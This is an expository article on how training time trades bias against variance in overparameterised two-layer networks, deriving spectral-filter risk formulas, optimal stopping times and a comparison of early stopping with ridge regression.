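# How Training Time Controls Bias and Variance in Overparameterised Two-Layer Networks

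## Two-layer networks, gradient flow and the two sources of error

A neural network is a function with many parameters, which training adjusts until the function's outputs match a set of labelled examples. The simplest kind that can represent complicated functions has two layers. With enough parameters, it can match every example exactly, including those with wrong labels, and still predict well on new inputs. It often predicts better if training stops before the match is complete. Statisticians split prediction error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part caused by randomness in the training labels. Training usually lowers bias and raises variance, so the length of training controls the balance between them, as model size does in older textbook accounts.

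### The network and the training clock

The network takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron. It computes the weighted sum $w_i \cdot x$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, called the activation, and adds the result to the output in proportion to $a_i$. A common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The number $m$ is the width, the vectors $w_i$ are the first-layer weights and the numbers $a_i$ are the second-layer weights. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses this form and also keeps every $w_i$ at length one for mathematical convenience. Other papers put $1/\sqrt{m}$ or no factor in front of the sum, and this choice affects how the network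 learns.

There are $md + m$ weights in all. The network is overparameterised when that number exceeds $n$, the number of training examples. The labels follow $y_i = f_*(x_i) + \xi_i$, where $f_*$ is the target function and the label noise $\xi_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. (The clash of symbols is standard: $\sigma$ with an argument is the activation, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance.) Training lowers the square loss

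$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

The training error is the mean squared prediction error on the training examples, and the test error is the expected squared prediction error on a new example. Some authors, such as Montanari and Urbani, include the factor ½ in both.

Gradient descent changes the full set of weights $W$ by small steps, $W^{(k)} = W^{(k-1)} - \eta\,\nabla L$, with step size $\eta$. Divide by $\eta$ and let it shrink to zero, and the difference on the left becomes a derivative:

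$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\nabla L(W(t)), \qquad t = k\eta .$$

This is gradient flow, and $t$ is the training time. A thousand steps of size 0.01 correspond to $t = 10$. For least squares, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, bound the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow by a quantity that is proportional to the step size $\eta$ and grows exponentially with $t$. The bound is loose late in training, when both paths settle on the same solution. For networks the evidence is empirical. Predictions that Montanari and Urbani derived from gradient flow closely matched runs of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. Papers also scale time differently. Montanari and Urbani, for instance, multiply the gradient by $n/d$, so their training times must be converted before they can be compared with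 those in other analyses.

### Bias and variance at time t

Keep the inputs and the initial weights as they are, redraw the label noise many times, and train afresh for time $t$ on each draw. Write $f_t$ for the resulting prediction and $\bar f_t$ for its average over the draws. The miss on a new example then has three pieces:

$$y - f_t(x) = \xi + \bigl(f_*(x) - \bar f_t(x)\bigr) + \bigl(\bar f_t(x) - f_t(x)\bigr).$$

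Square this and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the new noise $\xi$ is independent of the training labels, the last bracket averages to zero over draws, and the middle one does not depend on the draw. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{test error at } t] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl(\bar f_t - f_*\bigr)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\bigl(f_t - \bar f_t\bigr)^2}_{\text{variance}} + \sigma^2 .$$

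The last term does not depend on $t$. At $t = 0$ the weights do not yet depend on the labels, so the variance is zero and all of the error except $\sigma^2$ is bias.

*Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) gives the error at the end of training for a simple case. The network has no nonlinearity, a fixed second layer and a first layer that starts at zero. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is linear, with mean square $S$. When there are twice as many input dimensions as examples and both numbers are large, full training leaves a squared bias of $S/2$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$, whatever the width. If the label noise $\sigma^2$ exceeds $S/2$, the fully trained network predicts worse than the untrained one, which outputs zero everywhere. A short period of training still reduces the error, because near $t = 0$ the squared bias falls in proportion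 to $t$ while the variance grows only as $t^2$. With labels that noisy, stopping at some intermediate time therefore gives a lower error than either full training or none.

The textbook trade-off involves the same two terms but varies model size instead of training time. As fully trained models get larger, bias is expected to fall and variance to rise. For neural networks, this expectation goes back to a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and co-authors. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) tested it directly by training 50 networks with one hidden layer at each width, on resampled versions of standard image sets. Bias and variance both fell as the networks widened. This also happened with only 100 training images, but only when the step size was tuned separately for each width; with one common step size, bias no longer fell steadily.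 Widening a network therefore need not trade bias for variance, and training time is a better candidate for the axis on which a trade-off exists. Consistent with this, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) had found that the error at the best stopping time kept decreasing as the network grew, even with many more neurons than examples.

The variance that Neal and colleagues measured is broader than variance over label noise because it also includes the effects of the choice of training examples and the random initial weights. Two networks trained on identical data make different predictions if they start from different weights. Neal and colleagues found that the part of the variance due to initialisation and optimisation shrinks with width once the network is overparameterised, while the part due to sampling levels off. *Double Trouble in Double Descent*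 (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) separates the variances due to label noise, initialisation and sampling for a network with a random, frozen first layer.

These conventions can change how much of the error is attributed to bias and how much to variance. For a network of that type, near the width at which it first becomes able to fit all its training labels, Ba and colleagues find that the bias diverges, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues find that it stays finite and attribute the whole peak to variance from label noise and initialisation. These findings are compatible because Ba and colleagues hold the inputs and the frozen weights fixed, so error due to a particular draw of either counts as bias, while d'Ascoli and colleagues average over both. The split among variances also depends partly on convention. According to *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance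 Decomposition* (2020), the peak is attributed to initialisation under one order of averaging and to sampling under the reverse order, although it comes from the interaction between the two. Variance over label noise alone, for given inputs and initial weights, avoids most of this ambiguity and isolates the quantity that early stopping is supposed to limit.

### Fitting pure noise

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including any noise, so that $f(x_i) = y_i$ for all $i$. In classification, assigning every training example to its labelled class is a weaker condition, which a network can meet long before the square loss reaches zero.

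Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily networks can fit their training data. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Trained on the true labels, it classified all the training images correctly and 50.51% of the test images. That is about five times the rate of guessing, but well below the roughly 86% that a convolutional network in the same study reached without explicit regularisation. When they replaced every training label with a random one and changed nothing else, the network still fitted 99.34% of the training labels, but its test accuracy dropped to 10.61%.

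They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only $2n + d$ weights to fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs. The construction projects the inputs onto a direction along which no two coincide, which takes $d$ weights. Each of $n$ neurons then gets a threshold, placed so that thresholds and projected inputs alternate along the line. The neuron with the lowest threshold responds to every input, the next to all but one, and so on, so the matrix of responses is triangular with a nonzero diagonal. This matrix is invertible, so one can solve for the output weights whatever the labels are. For the CIFAR10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the construction needs 102,352 weights, a twelfth of the number in their network.

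Parameter count therefore cannot explain the good predictions, because it was identical in the two runs. Any guarantee based on it alone must also cover the run on random labels, where training and test accuracy differ by 89 points. Assuming that the network is effectively a simple model does not save the classical account either, because a simple model would have had a high training error on random labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. How surprising these results are is disputed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that statisticians have worked for decades with models that have arbitrarily many parameters and generalise well, which suggests that the results are less a paradox than a reason to stop relying on parameter counts.

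The weights change during a single run, so each $t$ gives a different rule for turning labels into predictions. Each rule is a different estimator in the statistical sense, although the architecture and the number of parameters stay the same. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) therefore treats the training trajectory as part of the estimator, and the number of steps as a statistical choice as well as a computational one. Montanari and Urbani give a reason why an early network may be unable to fit noise that the same network fits later. Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 that a two-layer network's capacity to match random labels is at most proportional to the average size of its second-layer weights times $\sqrt{d/n}$. To interpolate pure noise, the second-layer weights must reach order $\sigma\sqrt{n/d}$, which takes time if they start small.

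The evidence that stopping before that happens improves test performance is more mixed than the usual advice suggests. Zhang and colleagues found a possible benefit on ImageNet, where one deep network's test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and ended at 59.80%, but they found none on CIFAR10. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks with roughly 1, 10 and 100 parameters per example on images, 20% of which had random labels. Shallow and fixed-feature models got worse late in training, but large, deep convolutional networks reached their best test error after fitting all the random labels and barely deteriorated afterwards.

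### Fixed features and learned features

If we freeze the first layer at its random starting values and train only the $a_i$, the network is a linear model, a weighted sum of $m$ fixed features $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$. Training both layers can lead to nearly the same behaviour. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the network follows the path of its own linear approximation around the initial weights until training stops. This fixed-feature training happens when the loss can fall a long way before the weights have moved enough to alter the features, and multiplying the network's output by a large constant is enough to cause it. In feature learning, by contrast, the first-layer weights turn towards the directions of the input that matter for the label.

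The scale of the initial weights largely determines which regime applies. In the formula above, with its factor $1/m$, initial second-layer weights of order $\sqrt{m}$ put a wide network in the fixed-feature regime, while weights of order one allow it to learn features. Large width alone does not make training lazy, as *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states explicitly, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same change of regime in networks of ordinary width. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the regimes that depends on both the overall scale and the relative scale of the layers, and in which intermediate settings are sometimes best.

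The regime can greatly affect test error. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on a target made of three neurons in 100 dimensions and found that larger initial weights gave higher test error. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler two-layer model with a linear target. They found that when only a few of the target's $d$ coefficients are nonzero, the number of examples needed grows with $\log d$ for a small initial scale and with $d$ for a large one.

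### Notation for coefficients and noise

When the features are fixed, the model's kernel $k(x, x')$ determines how it learns by measuring how similar two inputs are. The kernel expands as $k(x,x') = \sum_j \lambda_j e_j(x) e_j(x')$, where the functions $e_j$ are orthonormal. Each $e_j$ is called a mode, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ sets how fast training fits it. The target expands in the same modes as $f_* = \sum_j \theta_j e_j$, where the $\theta_j$ are the true coefficients.

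Nobody observes $\theta_j$ directly. The data supply a noisy version,

$$z_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, e_j(x_i) \approx \theta_j + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance } \epsilon^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

because averaging $n$ independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$ divides the variance by $n$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 examples, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and a true coefficient much smaller than that is lost in the noise. The symbols follow Li and Lin (2024), in *Improving Adaptivity via Over-Parameterization in Sequence Models*, whose simplified model takes the $z_j$ as its data and neglects the further error that comes from seeing only $n$ inputs. An estimate of $\theta_j$ at time $t$ has a signal part, which comes from $\theta_j$, and a noise part, which comes from the rest of $z_j$. Since the modes are orthonormal, squared errors in the coefficients simply add up to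 the error of the prediction.

In classification, $r$ is the fraction of training labels that are random or flipped. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so at $r = 0.2$, 10% of the training labels are wrong if the noise is random and 20% are wrong if it comes from flipping. The misclassification rate does not split neatly into bias and variance as squared error does, but Neal and colleagues show that it is at most four times the squared-error risk.

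## Fixed features: each direction is fitted at its own speed

With fixed features, training is simple enough to solve almost completely, because one approximation separates the modes so that each coefficient follows its own short equation.

### From kernel regression to separate coordinates

Give each mode the feature $\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,e_j(x)$, so that products of features add up to the kernel, and write the prediction as $f(x) = \sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\beta_j\,e_j(x)$. Training changes only the weights $\beta_j$, which start at zero. The model's estimate of $\theta_j$ is then $\hat\theta_j = \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\beta_j$, and gradient flow on the square loss gives

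$$\frac{d\beta_j}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\Bigl(z_j - \sum_l G_{jl}\,\hat\theta_l\Bigr), \qquad G_{jl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e_j(x_i)\,e_l(x_i).$$

The matrix $G$ couples the modes. Two modes are orthogonal over the whole distribution of inputs, but on $n$ particular inputs they overlap a little, so an error in one changes the gradient of the other. As $n$ grows, the law of large numbers takes $G_{jj}$ to one and every other entry to zero. Li and Lin therefore replace $G$ by the identity. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ then leaves

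$$\frac{d\hat\theta_j}{dt} = \lambda_j\,(z_j - \hat\theta_j), \qquad z_j = \theta_j + \nu_j,$$

where $\nu_j$ is the noise in $z_j$, with variance $\epsilon^2 = \sigma^2/n$ as before. This is the sequence model: a list of noisy numbers $z_j$, each of which training approaches at its own speed. The eigenvalue enters as a product of two square roots. A small feature produces a small gradient for its weight, and a given change in that weight then has little effect on the prediction.

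The law of large numbers works for any fixed set of modes, but a kernel can have infinitely many modes and there are only $n$ inputs, so the approximation must fail somewhere. In *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*, Li, Gan and colleagues (2024) showed where it fails for inputs of fixed dimension and eigenvalues that decay as $j^{-\gamma}$. Under a regularity condition on the modes, the error of kernel gradient flow, averaged over the label noise, equals the bias plus variance of the sequence model, up to a factor that tends to one. This holds as long as $t$ grows no faster than $n^a$ for some $a < \gamma$. Training reaches the $n$th mode at $t = n^\gamma$, since $\lambda_n t = 1$ there, so the sequence model is accurate while training has fitted far fewer than $n$ modes. They also proved that from about $t = n^\gamma$ on, the error is at least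 of order $\sigma^2/(\ln n)^4$, which decreases very slowly as $n$ grows.

A second result suggests that the details of the inputs matter little before then. *Generalization error of spectral algorithms* (2024) compares a similar simplified model of noisy observations with two quite different models of the data. When labels are noisy and eigenvalues follow a power law, the simplified model gives the asymptotically exact loss for both.

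### The exponential filter

Starting from zero, the solution for each mode is

$$\hat\theta_j(t) = (1 - e^{-\lambda_j t})\,z_j = \underbrace{(1 - e^{-\lambda_j t})\,\theta_j}_{\text{signal part}} + \underbrace{(1 - e^{-\lambda_j t})\,\nu_j}_{\text{noise part}} .$$

The factor in front, the spectral filter, rises from zero to one and passes one half at $t = 0.69/\lambda_j$. For an eigenvalue of 1 that happens at $t = 0.69$, and for an eigenvalue of 0.01 at $t = 69$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ has the factor $1 - (1-\eta\lambda_j)^k$ after $k$ steps, which is almost the same number. With $\lambda_j = 1$, 240 steps of size 0.01 leave 9.0% of $z_j$ unfitted, and gradient flow run to $t = 2.4$ leaves 9.1%. (Ridge regression, which penalises large weights instead of stopping early, has a filter of a different shape.)

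In each mode, the signal and noise parts are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays at $\theta_j/\nu_j$ throughout training and no stopping time can improve it. Stopping early can shrink a noisy coefficient towards zero, which is somewhat useful, but it can favour signal over noise only because different modes are fitted at different speeds.

Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, show that differences in learning speed can affect whether a signal stays visible as training continues. They split the weight matrix of a linear model into a noise part and a "teacher part", and call the signal visible when one eigenvalue of the symmetrised matrix lies apart from the bulk of eigenvalues produced by noise. If all directions learn at the same speed, the signal either never appears or appears and stays. If half of the directions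 learn a hundred times more slowly than the rest, a signal of intermediate strength appears, then disappears as noise builds up in the slow directions. They conjecture that these are the only possibilities, and support this by evaluating exact formulas numerically. In their simulations, the signal also appeared temporarily with a power-law spectrum and in nonlinear networks.

### Bias falls and variance rises

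Subtracting the true coefficient from the estimate gives

$$\hat\theta_j(t) - \theta_j = -e^{-\lambda_j t}\,\theta_j + (1 - e^{-\lambda_j t})\,\nu_j .$$

Squaring this, averaging over the noise and summing over the modes gives the risk, which is the test error without the constant $\sigma^2$:

$$R(t) = \underbrace{\sum_j e^{-2\lambda_j t}\,\theta_j^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\epsilon^2 \sum_j (1 - e^{-\lambda_j t})^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

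Every term of the first sum falls with $t$ and every term of the second rises, so with fixed features, more training never increases bias or reduces variance.

Near $t = 0$ the squared bias falls by $2t\sum_j \lambda_j\theta_j^2$, while the variance is only about $\epsilon^2 t^2 \sum_j \lambda_j^2$. As in the linear network of the previous section, a short period of training therefore gives a lower error than no training, if the target has a nonzero coefficient in at least one mode with a positive eigenvalue. The size of the benefit depends on the spectrum and can be negligible.

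Later the variance of each mode levels off, approaching $\epsilon^2$ exponentially. Bühlmann and Yu reported similar behaviour in 2003 for boosting, which builds a predictor by adding simple ones in sequence. According to Neal and colleagues, Bühlmann and Yu found that variance grows at an exponentially decaying rate and called this an "exponential bias-variance tradeoff".

### The best time for one mode, and for many

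Consider a single mode and write $u = e^{-\lambda_j t}$ for the fraction not yet fitted. Its risk is $u^2\theta_j^2 + (1-u)^2\epsilon^2$, which is smallest at $u = \epsilon^2/(\theta_j^2 + \epsilon^2)$. In terms of time,

$$t_j = \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\,\ln\!\Bigl(1 + \frac{\theta_j^2}{\epsilon^2}\Bigr).$$

At that moment the risk of the mode is $\theta_j^2\epsilon^2/(\theta_j^2+\epsilon^2)$, which is lower than both the initial value $\theta_j^2$ and the final value $\epsilon^2$. The best training time is zero for a mode that contains only noise, and infinite only when there is no noise. It depends logarithmically on the signal-to-noise ratio and is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. Raising $\theta_j^2/\epsilon^2$ from 10 to 1,000 increases $\lambda_j t_j$ from 2.4 to 6.9, whereas making the eigenvalue a hundred times smaller makes the best time a hundred times longer.

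The same logarithm appears in ordinary linear regression. Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, studied gradient flow on $d$ independent Gaussian inputs of unit variance, where all the population eigenvalues equal one. When $n$ is well above $d$, they prove that the best time is, up to constant factors,

$$\ln\!\Bigl(1 + \frac{n\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

This is the one-mode formula with $\lambda = 1$, noise variance $\sigma^2/n$ and the average squared coefficient $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/d$ in place of $\theta_j^2$. When $n$ is well below $d$, the sequence model no longer applies, because the $n$ directions the data span have eigenvalues of about $d/n$ instead of one. These directions are fitted faster, and the best stopping time is of order $n/d$ times a logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

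The best stopping time gets shorter as input features are added, provided that the existing features already contain everything the label depends on. When the model has too few of the relevant features, adding more lengthens the best stopping time. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, with 20% label noise, the best stopping time of deep networks fell as the networks got wider, which matches the first case.

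With unequal eigenvalues, one stopping time has to serve all the modes. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero gives the condition

$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,e^{-\lambda_j t}\Bigl[\epsilon^2(1 - e^{-\lambda_j t}) - \theta_j^2\,e^{-\lambda_j t}\Bigr] = 0 .$$

The bracket is negative for a mode that has not reached its own best time and positive for one that has passed it. At the best common time, the gain from further training in the first group exactly offsets the loss in the second. The best times $t_j$ all equal a single time $t$ only if $\theta_j^2 = \epsilon^2(e^{\lambda_j t}-1)$ for every mode, and there is no reason to expect real targets to satisfy this. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) derives an explicit condition of this kind for gradient flow on a finite sample with power-law eigenvalues, assuming a best time exists.

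### An example, and the same example reversed

Suppose one mode has eigenvalue 1 and true coefficient 1, and 100 further modes have eigenvalue 0.01 and contain only noise. Let $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$ throughout. The risk is

$$R(t) = e^{-2t} + 0.1\,(1-e^{-t})^2 + 10\,(1-e^{-0.01t})^2 .$$

The risk starts at 1, all of it bias. The best time for the signal mode is $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$, when the three terms are 0.008, 0.083 and 0.006, for a total of about 0.097. By then the model has fitted 91% of the signal and only 2.4% of the noise in the other modes. The noise modes make the total risk reach its minimum of 0.096 slightly earlier, at $t \approx 2.2$. After $t \approx 36$ the model predicts worse than it did before training. At convergence the risk is 10.1, with 10 from the hundred noise modes and 0.1 from the signal mode.

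If we swap the eigenvalues, so that the signal has eigenvalue 0.01 and the noise modes have eigenvalue 1, the data are as informative as before and the final risk is still 10.1.

| Training time | Risk, signal in the fast mode | Risk, signal in the slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 0.097 | 9.22 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 10.82 |
| 100 | 4.10 | 10.18 |
| Convergence | 10.10 | 10.10 |

In the reversed case, the best stopping time is about 0.001, which lowers the risk only from 1 to 0.99999, so the stopped model is in effect untrained. The signal mode doesn't reach its own best stopping time until $t \approx 240$, long after the model has fitted the noise in all the other modes. Stopping early still limits variance, but only by preventing the model from learning anything. The risk peaks at about 10.85 near $t = 7$, falls to 10.09 at $t \approx 240$ and then rises slowly to its limit.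 A falling bias and a rising variance can therefore add up to a curve with more than one minimum.

### The classical rates

Real problems have many modes, with signal and noise in all of them. The classical analysis describes these problems with two numbers. The exponent $\gamma > 1$ sets how fast the eigenvalues decay, with $\lambda_j \approx j^{-\gamma}$. The smoothness $s$ of the target is defined by requiring $\sum_j \theta_j^2\,\lambda_j^{-s}$ to stay below a fixed bound, so a larger $s$ forces the coefficients in slow modes to be smaller.

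Both parts of the risk then reduce to powers of $t$. For the bias, write each term as $\lambda_j^s e^{-2\lambda_j t}$ times $\theta_j^2\lambda_j^{-s}$. The first factor is never larger than a constant times $t^{-s}$, and the second has a bounded sum, so the squared bias is at most of order $t^{-s}$. For the variance, count the modes that training has reached by time $t$, those with $\lambda_j t > 1$. There are about $t^{1/\gamma}$ of them, and each contributes roughly $\sigma^2/n$. The slower modes together add an amount of the same order. The total is therefore

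$$R(t) \lesssim t^{-s} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t^{1/\gamma},$$

and for fixed $\sigma^2$ the two terms balance at

$$t \approx n^{\gamma/(s\gamma+1)}, \qquad R \approx n^{-s\gamma/(s\gamma+1)} .$$

With $\gamma = 2$, $s = 1$ and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, training should stop near $t = 464$, after fitting about 22 modes, with a risk of about 0.002. More data justify longer training because each mode is less noisy. Training should stop earlier for a smoother target, at about $t = 40$ when $s = 2$. The eigenvalues affect the stopping time more than the final accuracy. Li and Lin point out that two kernels with the same modes in the same order reach the same rate for a given target, even if their eigenvalues decay at different speeds. The rate depends only on the product of $s$ and $\gamma$, and a larger $\gamma$ means a correspondingly smaller $s$.

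The idea of balancing the two errors by choosing when to stop predates the sharp rate. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) compares two training paths that both start from zero, one computed from the sample and the other from the full data distribution. The second path converges to the target, and its remaining distance from the target is the bias. The gap between the paths is the variance, which grows during training. For a constant step size, the paper's stopping rule is a number of steps proportional to $n^{1/(s+2)}$, with a bound on the squared error of order $n^{-s/(s+2)}$.

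They described these rates as suboptimal, and the bound does not depend on how fast the eigenvalues decay. At $s = 1$ it falls as $n^{-1/3}$, whereas the sharp rate for $\gamma = 2$ is $n^{-2/3}$. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, later obtained optimal rates for polynomially decaying eigenvalues with a rule that computes the stopping time from the training data. The theorem of Li, Gan and colleagues gives the error itself at each time, so it establishes that the error traces a U-shape as training proceeds, which balancing two upper bounds cannot do.

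The rate is minimax optimal, meaning no method can guarantee a faster one for every target of smoothness $s$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, caution that minimax optimality is a worst-case standard for a whole class of functions. For a particular target, different features may do far better.

### Does the signal lie in the fast modes?

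The favourable results all depend on the target having most of its weight in modes with large eigenvalues. This assumption enters the rates through $s$, which measures smoothness relative to the kernel. Yao and colleagues describe their version of the condition as, roughly, a low-pass filter on the target that amplifies the components with large eigenvalues and attenuates the others. Gradient flow does not produce this condition, because it fits fast modes first regardless of how much of the target they contain, as the reversed example shows. Li, Zhang and colleagues accordingly define alignment using the features before training starts, as the share of the target's squared coefficients in modes with large eigenvalues.

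Li and Lin worked out the cost of poor alignment. Sort the coefficients by size, and suppose that the $k$th largest has magnitude $k^{-(p+1)/2}$ but sits at position $k^q$ in the order of the eigenvalues. If $q = 1$ the two orders agree, and a larger $q$ means a worse match. To reach the $k$th largest coefficient, training must fit about $k^q$ modes and take in the noise of all of them. After fitting $J$ modes, the variance is of order $J/n$ and the squared bias of order $J^{-p/q}$. Balancing them gives a risk of order

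$$n^{-p/(p+q)} \quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{-p/(p+1)} .$$

For $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and their simulations of gradient descent in the sequence model gave 0.33. At 10,000 examples, again ignoring constants, the risk is 0.046 instead of 0.01. This is the result with the best possible stopping time, which depends on the unknown $p$ and $q$.

Such a mismatch arises easily, for example when the target depends on only $d_0$ of the $d$ input coordinates. Suppose the target also has $r$ derivatives in the mean-square sense. A standard kernel that treats all coordinates alike gives large eigenvalues to slow oscillations in every direction, including the irrelevant ones. Li and Lin show that its risk falls as $n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$. The risk falls as $n^{-2r/(2r+d_0)}$ for a kernel that has the same modes but nonzero eigenvalues only for oscillations in the relevant coordinates.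 With $r = 2$, $d = 20$ and $d_0 = 2$, halving the risk takes 64 times as much data with the first kernel and less than three times as much with the second.

They also looked for misalignment in two standard regression datasets, Californian house prices and concrete strength. In both, a few coefficients were far larger than the rest, and these appeared as isolated spikes instead of declining in the order of the eigenvalues. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the smooth decay that the classical rates assume. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because the test used one family of oscillating functions, which are the exact modes of the kernel only for uniformly distributed inputs.

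Even when the signal lies in the fast modes, the best stopping time may be infinite. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that in classification with a fixed kernel, whether early stopping helps depends on the relative strength of the kernel's linear and higher-order components. A fixed-feature model cannot correct a poor match between the signal and the fast modes, because its eigenvalues stay fixed. If training can also change the eigenvalues, it can move modes with strong signal up the eigenvalue order. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) identifies conditions under which this reordering improves the alignment.

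## Early stopping compared with a ridge penalty, and how to choose the time

Stopping early shrinks the coefficients of a fixed-feature model towards zero, especially those of slow modes. Ridge regression has a similar effect, but it adds a penalty on large weights to the loss and minimises the sum completely. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat the strongest directions, and this determines which predicts better on a given problem.

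### Two filters

In the sequence model, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_j \bigl(z_j - \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\beta_j\bigr)^2 + \kappa \sum_j \beta_j^2 ,$$

where $\kappa > 0$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta_j = \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,z_j/(\lambda_j+\kappa)$, so the estimated coefficient is

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \kappa}\, z_j .$$

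The fraction in front is the ridge filter. Gradient flow has $1 - e^{-\lambda_j t}$ in the same place. To find the penalty that would shrink a mode exactly as much as stopping at time $t$, set the two equal and solve:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda t} - 1}.$$

When $\lambda t$ is small, the denominator is about $\lambda t$ and the penalty is about $1/t$. When $\lambda t$ is large, the penalty is nearly zero. No single $\kappa$ therefore reproduces a stopping time in all modes at once. At $t = 10$, the natural ridge penalty for comparison is 0.1:

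| Eigenvalue | Fitted by gradient flow at t = 10 | Fitted by ridge with κ = 0.1 | Penalty equivalent to stopping at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 0.000045 |

Ridge and gradient flow give nearly the same result in the weak direction. In the strong direction, ridge leaves a tenth of the coefficient unfitted, while gradient flow leaves almost none.

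The formula also holds outside the sequence model. Ali and colleagues show that for least squares on any fixed inputs, the weights at time $t$ exactly minimise the squared loss plus a quadratic penalty. The penalty's strength in each direction is the $\kappa$ above, with the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix in place of $\lambda$.

### How far apart the errors can be

Ali and colleagues then proved that, when $\kappa = 1/t$, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge at every $t$.

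The proof compares the methods one direction at a time, with $x = \lambda t$. Gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the signal unfitted and ridge leaves $1/(1+x)$, which is at least as large, so gradient flow never has the larger bias. It fits more of the noise, because its filter exceeds the ridge filter by a factor of up to 1.2985, reached near $x = 1.8$. Squaring this factor gives the bound, so the possible 69% excess comes entirely from variance.

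The bound requires that training starts from zero, the target is linear in the features, and the label noise is uncorrelated with constant variance, but it places no conditions on the inputs. It holds for every such target when error is measured in the weights or in predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over targets whose weights point in a random direction, and they wrote that they did not know whether it holds in general.

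They also found that when each method has its best setting, the risk of gradient flow, again averaged over random directions, is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036.

### Which method wins

The best-time formula for a single mode gives an ideal unfitted fraction of $\epsilon^2/(\theta_j^2+\epsilon^2)$. Ridge leaves $\kappa/(\lambda_j+\kappa)$ unfitted, which is ideal in every mode if the squared coefficients $\theta_j^2$ are proportional to the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. For early stopping to be ideal in every mode, as shown earlier, they would have to grow like $e^{\lambda_j t}-1$, which is much faster. Ridge therefore suits targets that use all the weights $\beta_j$ about equally, and early stopping suits targets concentrated in strong directions.

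Stark and Steinberger (2025) study the first case in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*. They assume that the true weights on $d$ features are random, with mean zero, equal variance and expected total square $\tau^2$. The best ridge penalty is then $\kappa^* = \sigma^2 d/(\tau^2 n)$. They prove that gradient descent without a penalty does worse than ridge regression with this penalty at every stopping time, except in degenerate cases such as a sample covariance matrix with only one distinct nonzero eigenvalue. If the loss includes the penalty $\kappa^*$ and the step size is small enough, the error of gradient descent falls at every step and approaches that of the best ridge estimate, so stopping early only loses accuracy. These results can fail when the true weights align with the leading eigenvector.

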